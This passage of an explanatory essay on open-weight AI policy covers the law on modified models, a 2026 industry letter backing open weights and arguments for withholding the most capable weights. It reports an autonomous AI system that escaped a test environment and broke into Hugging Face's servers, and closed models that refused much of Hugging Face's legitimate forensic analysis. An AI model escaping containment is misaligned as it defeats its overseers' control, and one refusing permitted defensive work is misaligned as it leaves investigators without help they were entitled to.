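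Other rules still apply below the threshold. The upstream developer keeps its own duties, and an open-source licence doesn't exempt it from those on systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026, though developers of models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. A company that builds a modified model into a product may have duties as the provider of an AI system. Williams and colleagues also note that EU data protection law covers personal data used in fine-tuning.

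Criminal law can also apply to what people do with a model. Sharing non-consensual sexual images is illegal in both the UK and the US. But Transformer reported that in June 2026 neither country had an explicit ban in force on distributing the tools that make them, although the UK had passed one that was awaiting implementation. Most of these rules apply to a product, a use or a resulting harm, so they largely don't cover publishing a model without refusals.

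### Should the most capable weights be public?

In July 2026, 25 companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta, Nvidia and Hugging Face, signed *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a letter supporting open-weight models. By 2 August it had 235 signatories (Willison, *Open letters about AI development*, 2026). Google and OpenAI, which both sell mostly closed models, signed the letter, but Anthropic did not (Axios, *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI*, 2026).

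The letter argues that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies build on advanced models without paying to train their own. It says that customers can keep their data on their own machines and avoid depending on one supplier, and that competition lowers prices. The signatories also think openness improves security, because many independent teams can look for flaws and relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. They accept that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse, but they oppose a ban and ask governments to avoid premature restrictions.

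An attack on Hugging Face earlier that month supports their argument about defence. The company had a log of more than 17,000 actions by an autonomous AI system that had broken into its servers. To work out what had happened, Hugging Face first sent the material to closed models through commercial APIs. Fortune (2026) identifies them as Anthropic's Opus and Fable models and reports that they refused much of the work. The requests contained real attack commands, and the providers' safeguards couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker.

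Hugging Face then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from Z.AI, on its own machines. According to its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), the analysis took hours instead of days, and none of the stolen credentials in the log had to leave the company. Hugging Face advises other organisations to choose and test a model they can run themselves before an incident, but says its experience is not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

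The case for open models is particularly strong in safety research. Hossain and colleagues could compare the tamper resistance of 21 models because they could change the models' weights. Tse and colleagues add that public weights let outsiders check developers' claims and let communities adapt models to languages that commercial developers neglect.

Anthropic is the most prominent sceptic. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues that the risks of open weights grow with capability because nobody can revoke or update weights after release. The letter's comparison with open-source software doesn't fully address this argument. A programmer can read source code, find a flaw and correct it, but a model's dangerous abilities are spread across billions of numbers that nobody can read like source code. If a developer publishes a safer version, people who want the dangerous one can keep it.

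Keeping weights private doesn't guarantee safety either. The system that attacked Hugging Face was running on OpenAI's own models, which had escaped from a test environment. But once OpenAI knew about the attack, it could shut down or restrict those models, which nobody could have done for every copy of an open-weight model.

Both sides have money at stake. As Axios points out, Nvidia benefits when more models create demand for its chips, while Anthropic and OpenAI sell access to models that customers can't get elsewhere. These interests are a reason to check the companies' claims, but they don't show which side is right. A company can also support open weights and still worry about altered ones. The security company CrowdStrike signed the letter, and in November its chief executive, George Kurtz, told Stokel-Walker that models stripped of their refusals were "certainly problematic".

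The letter is least convincing where it asks for protections tied to harms that people have already demonstrated. Regulators can learn from the first cases when harms are small or reversible, but if a model could help someone start an epidemic, they would get the evidence only after the weights had spread. Before releasing such a model's weights, a developer should have to show that even a maliciously altered version would add little to the danger.

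This argument supports withholding only a few models. Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive evaluation for open-weight models that exceed the best closed ones, and much lighter measures for those well below that level. Most open-weight models would remain available, including many that are useful for defence. Hugging Face first tried closed models in its investigation, then succeeded without them. This shows that defenders need a capable model they control, but it doesn't show that the public needs the weights of every leading model.

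Withholding the weights of the most capable models would still hurt some defenders. Developers could give vetted security teams a copy in advance, but a small company might not qualify or might not apply until it was already under attack. Withholding weights also helps only until another developer publishes the weights of an equally capable model. *Beyond the Binary* cites a 2024 estimate by the research organisation Epoch AI that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task.
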